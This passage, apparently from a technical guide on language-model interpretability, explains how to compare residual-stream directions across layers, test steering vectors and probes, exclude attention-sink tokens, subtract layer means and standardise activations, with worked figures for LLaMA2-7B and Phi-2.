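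A calculation from the weights gives some evidence about that range. Tuomi ranked the neurons at one layer by how strongly a mean direction inhibits them and compared the ranking with how often they fire. With the layer's own mean, the rank correlation was about 0.95, but a high value is expected almost by construction. With layer 30's mean it was still 0.69 to 0.77, compared with at most 0.09 for a random direction. The means at layers 6 and 30 have a cosine of only 0.24, and in an untrained copy of the model the correlation followed the cosine. Training therefore seems to have made the neurons less sensitive to changes in the direction.

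The evidence is narrow. Both tests use the average residual stream instead of a concept direction. Tuomi also reports that the cosines between layers vary across other model families.

The same design can test steering vectors. A researcher with directions for one concept from layers 10 and 18 can add each at layer 18 with the same relative strength, such as 0.3, and compare the effects with that of a random direction of the same length. Keeping the target layer fixed matters because a change at layer 10 passes through more later blocks than the same change at layer 18.

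If the directions from layers 10 and 18 have a cosine of 0.5, adding layer 10's direction at strength 0.3 also adds 0.15 along layer 18's direction. A useful control is therefore to add layer 18's direction alone at strength 0.15. If layer 10's direction does no better than this control, the overlap alone can explain its effect. If it does much better, blocks after layer 18 must also respond to the part that doesn't overlap.

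For probes, the equivalent test is to train at one layer and measure accuracy at another. If the concept's component grows with the norm of the residual stream, a threshold learned at layer 10 is too low at layer 18. Standardising the activations at each layer first, or using a score that depends only on the ranking of examples, avoids mistaking this shift for a loss of the concept.

### Preparing streams for comparison

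Averages should exclude the first token, because otherwise subtracting the mean can create similarity between unrelated tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token of a 64-token text shifts the mean by a vector of norm 48. Subtracting this mean adds the same large component to every ordinary token, whose own norm is about 19, so two unrelated tokens end up with a cosine of about 0.86. In a 512-token text, the cosine is about 0.09.

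Dropping position 0 isn't always enough. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes models with further attention sinks that differ from the start token. Tuomi excludes the first 16 positions. Another option is to exclude every token whose norm is more than ten times the median at its layer, as for norm curves. The excluded tokens can be analyzed separately, because their near-constant directions are also informative.

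The next step is to subtract the mean, computed separately at each layer from texts like those under study. In Phi-2, the mean for prose had a cosine of only 0.76 to 0.84 with the mean for code. The mean's length was 33% to 44% of the average stream norm, so without the subtraction, two unrelated tokens of typical length would have an average cosine of about 0.11 to 0.19. A difference of means doesn't need the subtraction, because the shared mean cancels.

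Subtracting the mean is for analysis only. When Tuomi removed the stream's component along the mean direction at layer 6 of the running model, the predictions changed by a KL divergence of 1.43, compared with 0.02 for a random direction with a matched norm.

Standardising is worthwhile if one or a few coordinates hold a large share of the variance. It changes the units, so a direction found in standardised coordinates needs converting before use on the raw stream. A steering vector $v$ becomes $\sigma \odot v$, and probe weights $w$ become $w / \sigma$, with the division done elementwise. Coordinates with almost no variance need a minimum value for $\sigma_i$, because dividing by a tiny $\sigma_i$ amplifies noise.

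A useful report gives the norms and the average cosine of random pairs alongside the cosines. For example, a comparison of layers 10 and 18, with activations measured after each layer and the first 16 tokens excluded, might list median norms of 50 and 71, a cosine of 0.74 raw and 0.31 standardised, and an average random-pair cosine of 0.15 raw and 0.01 standardised.
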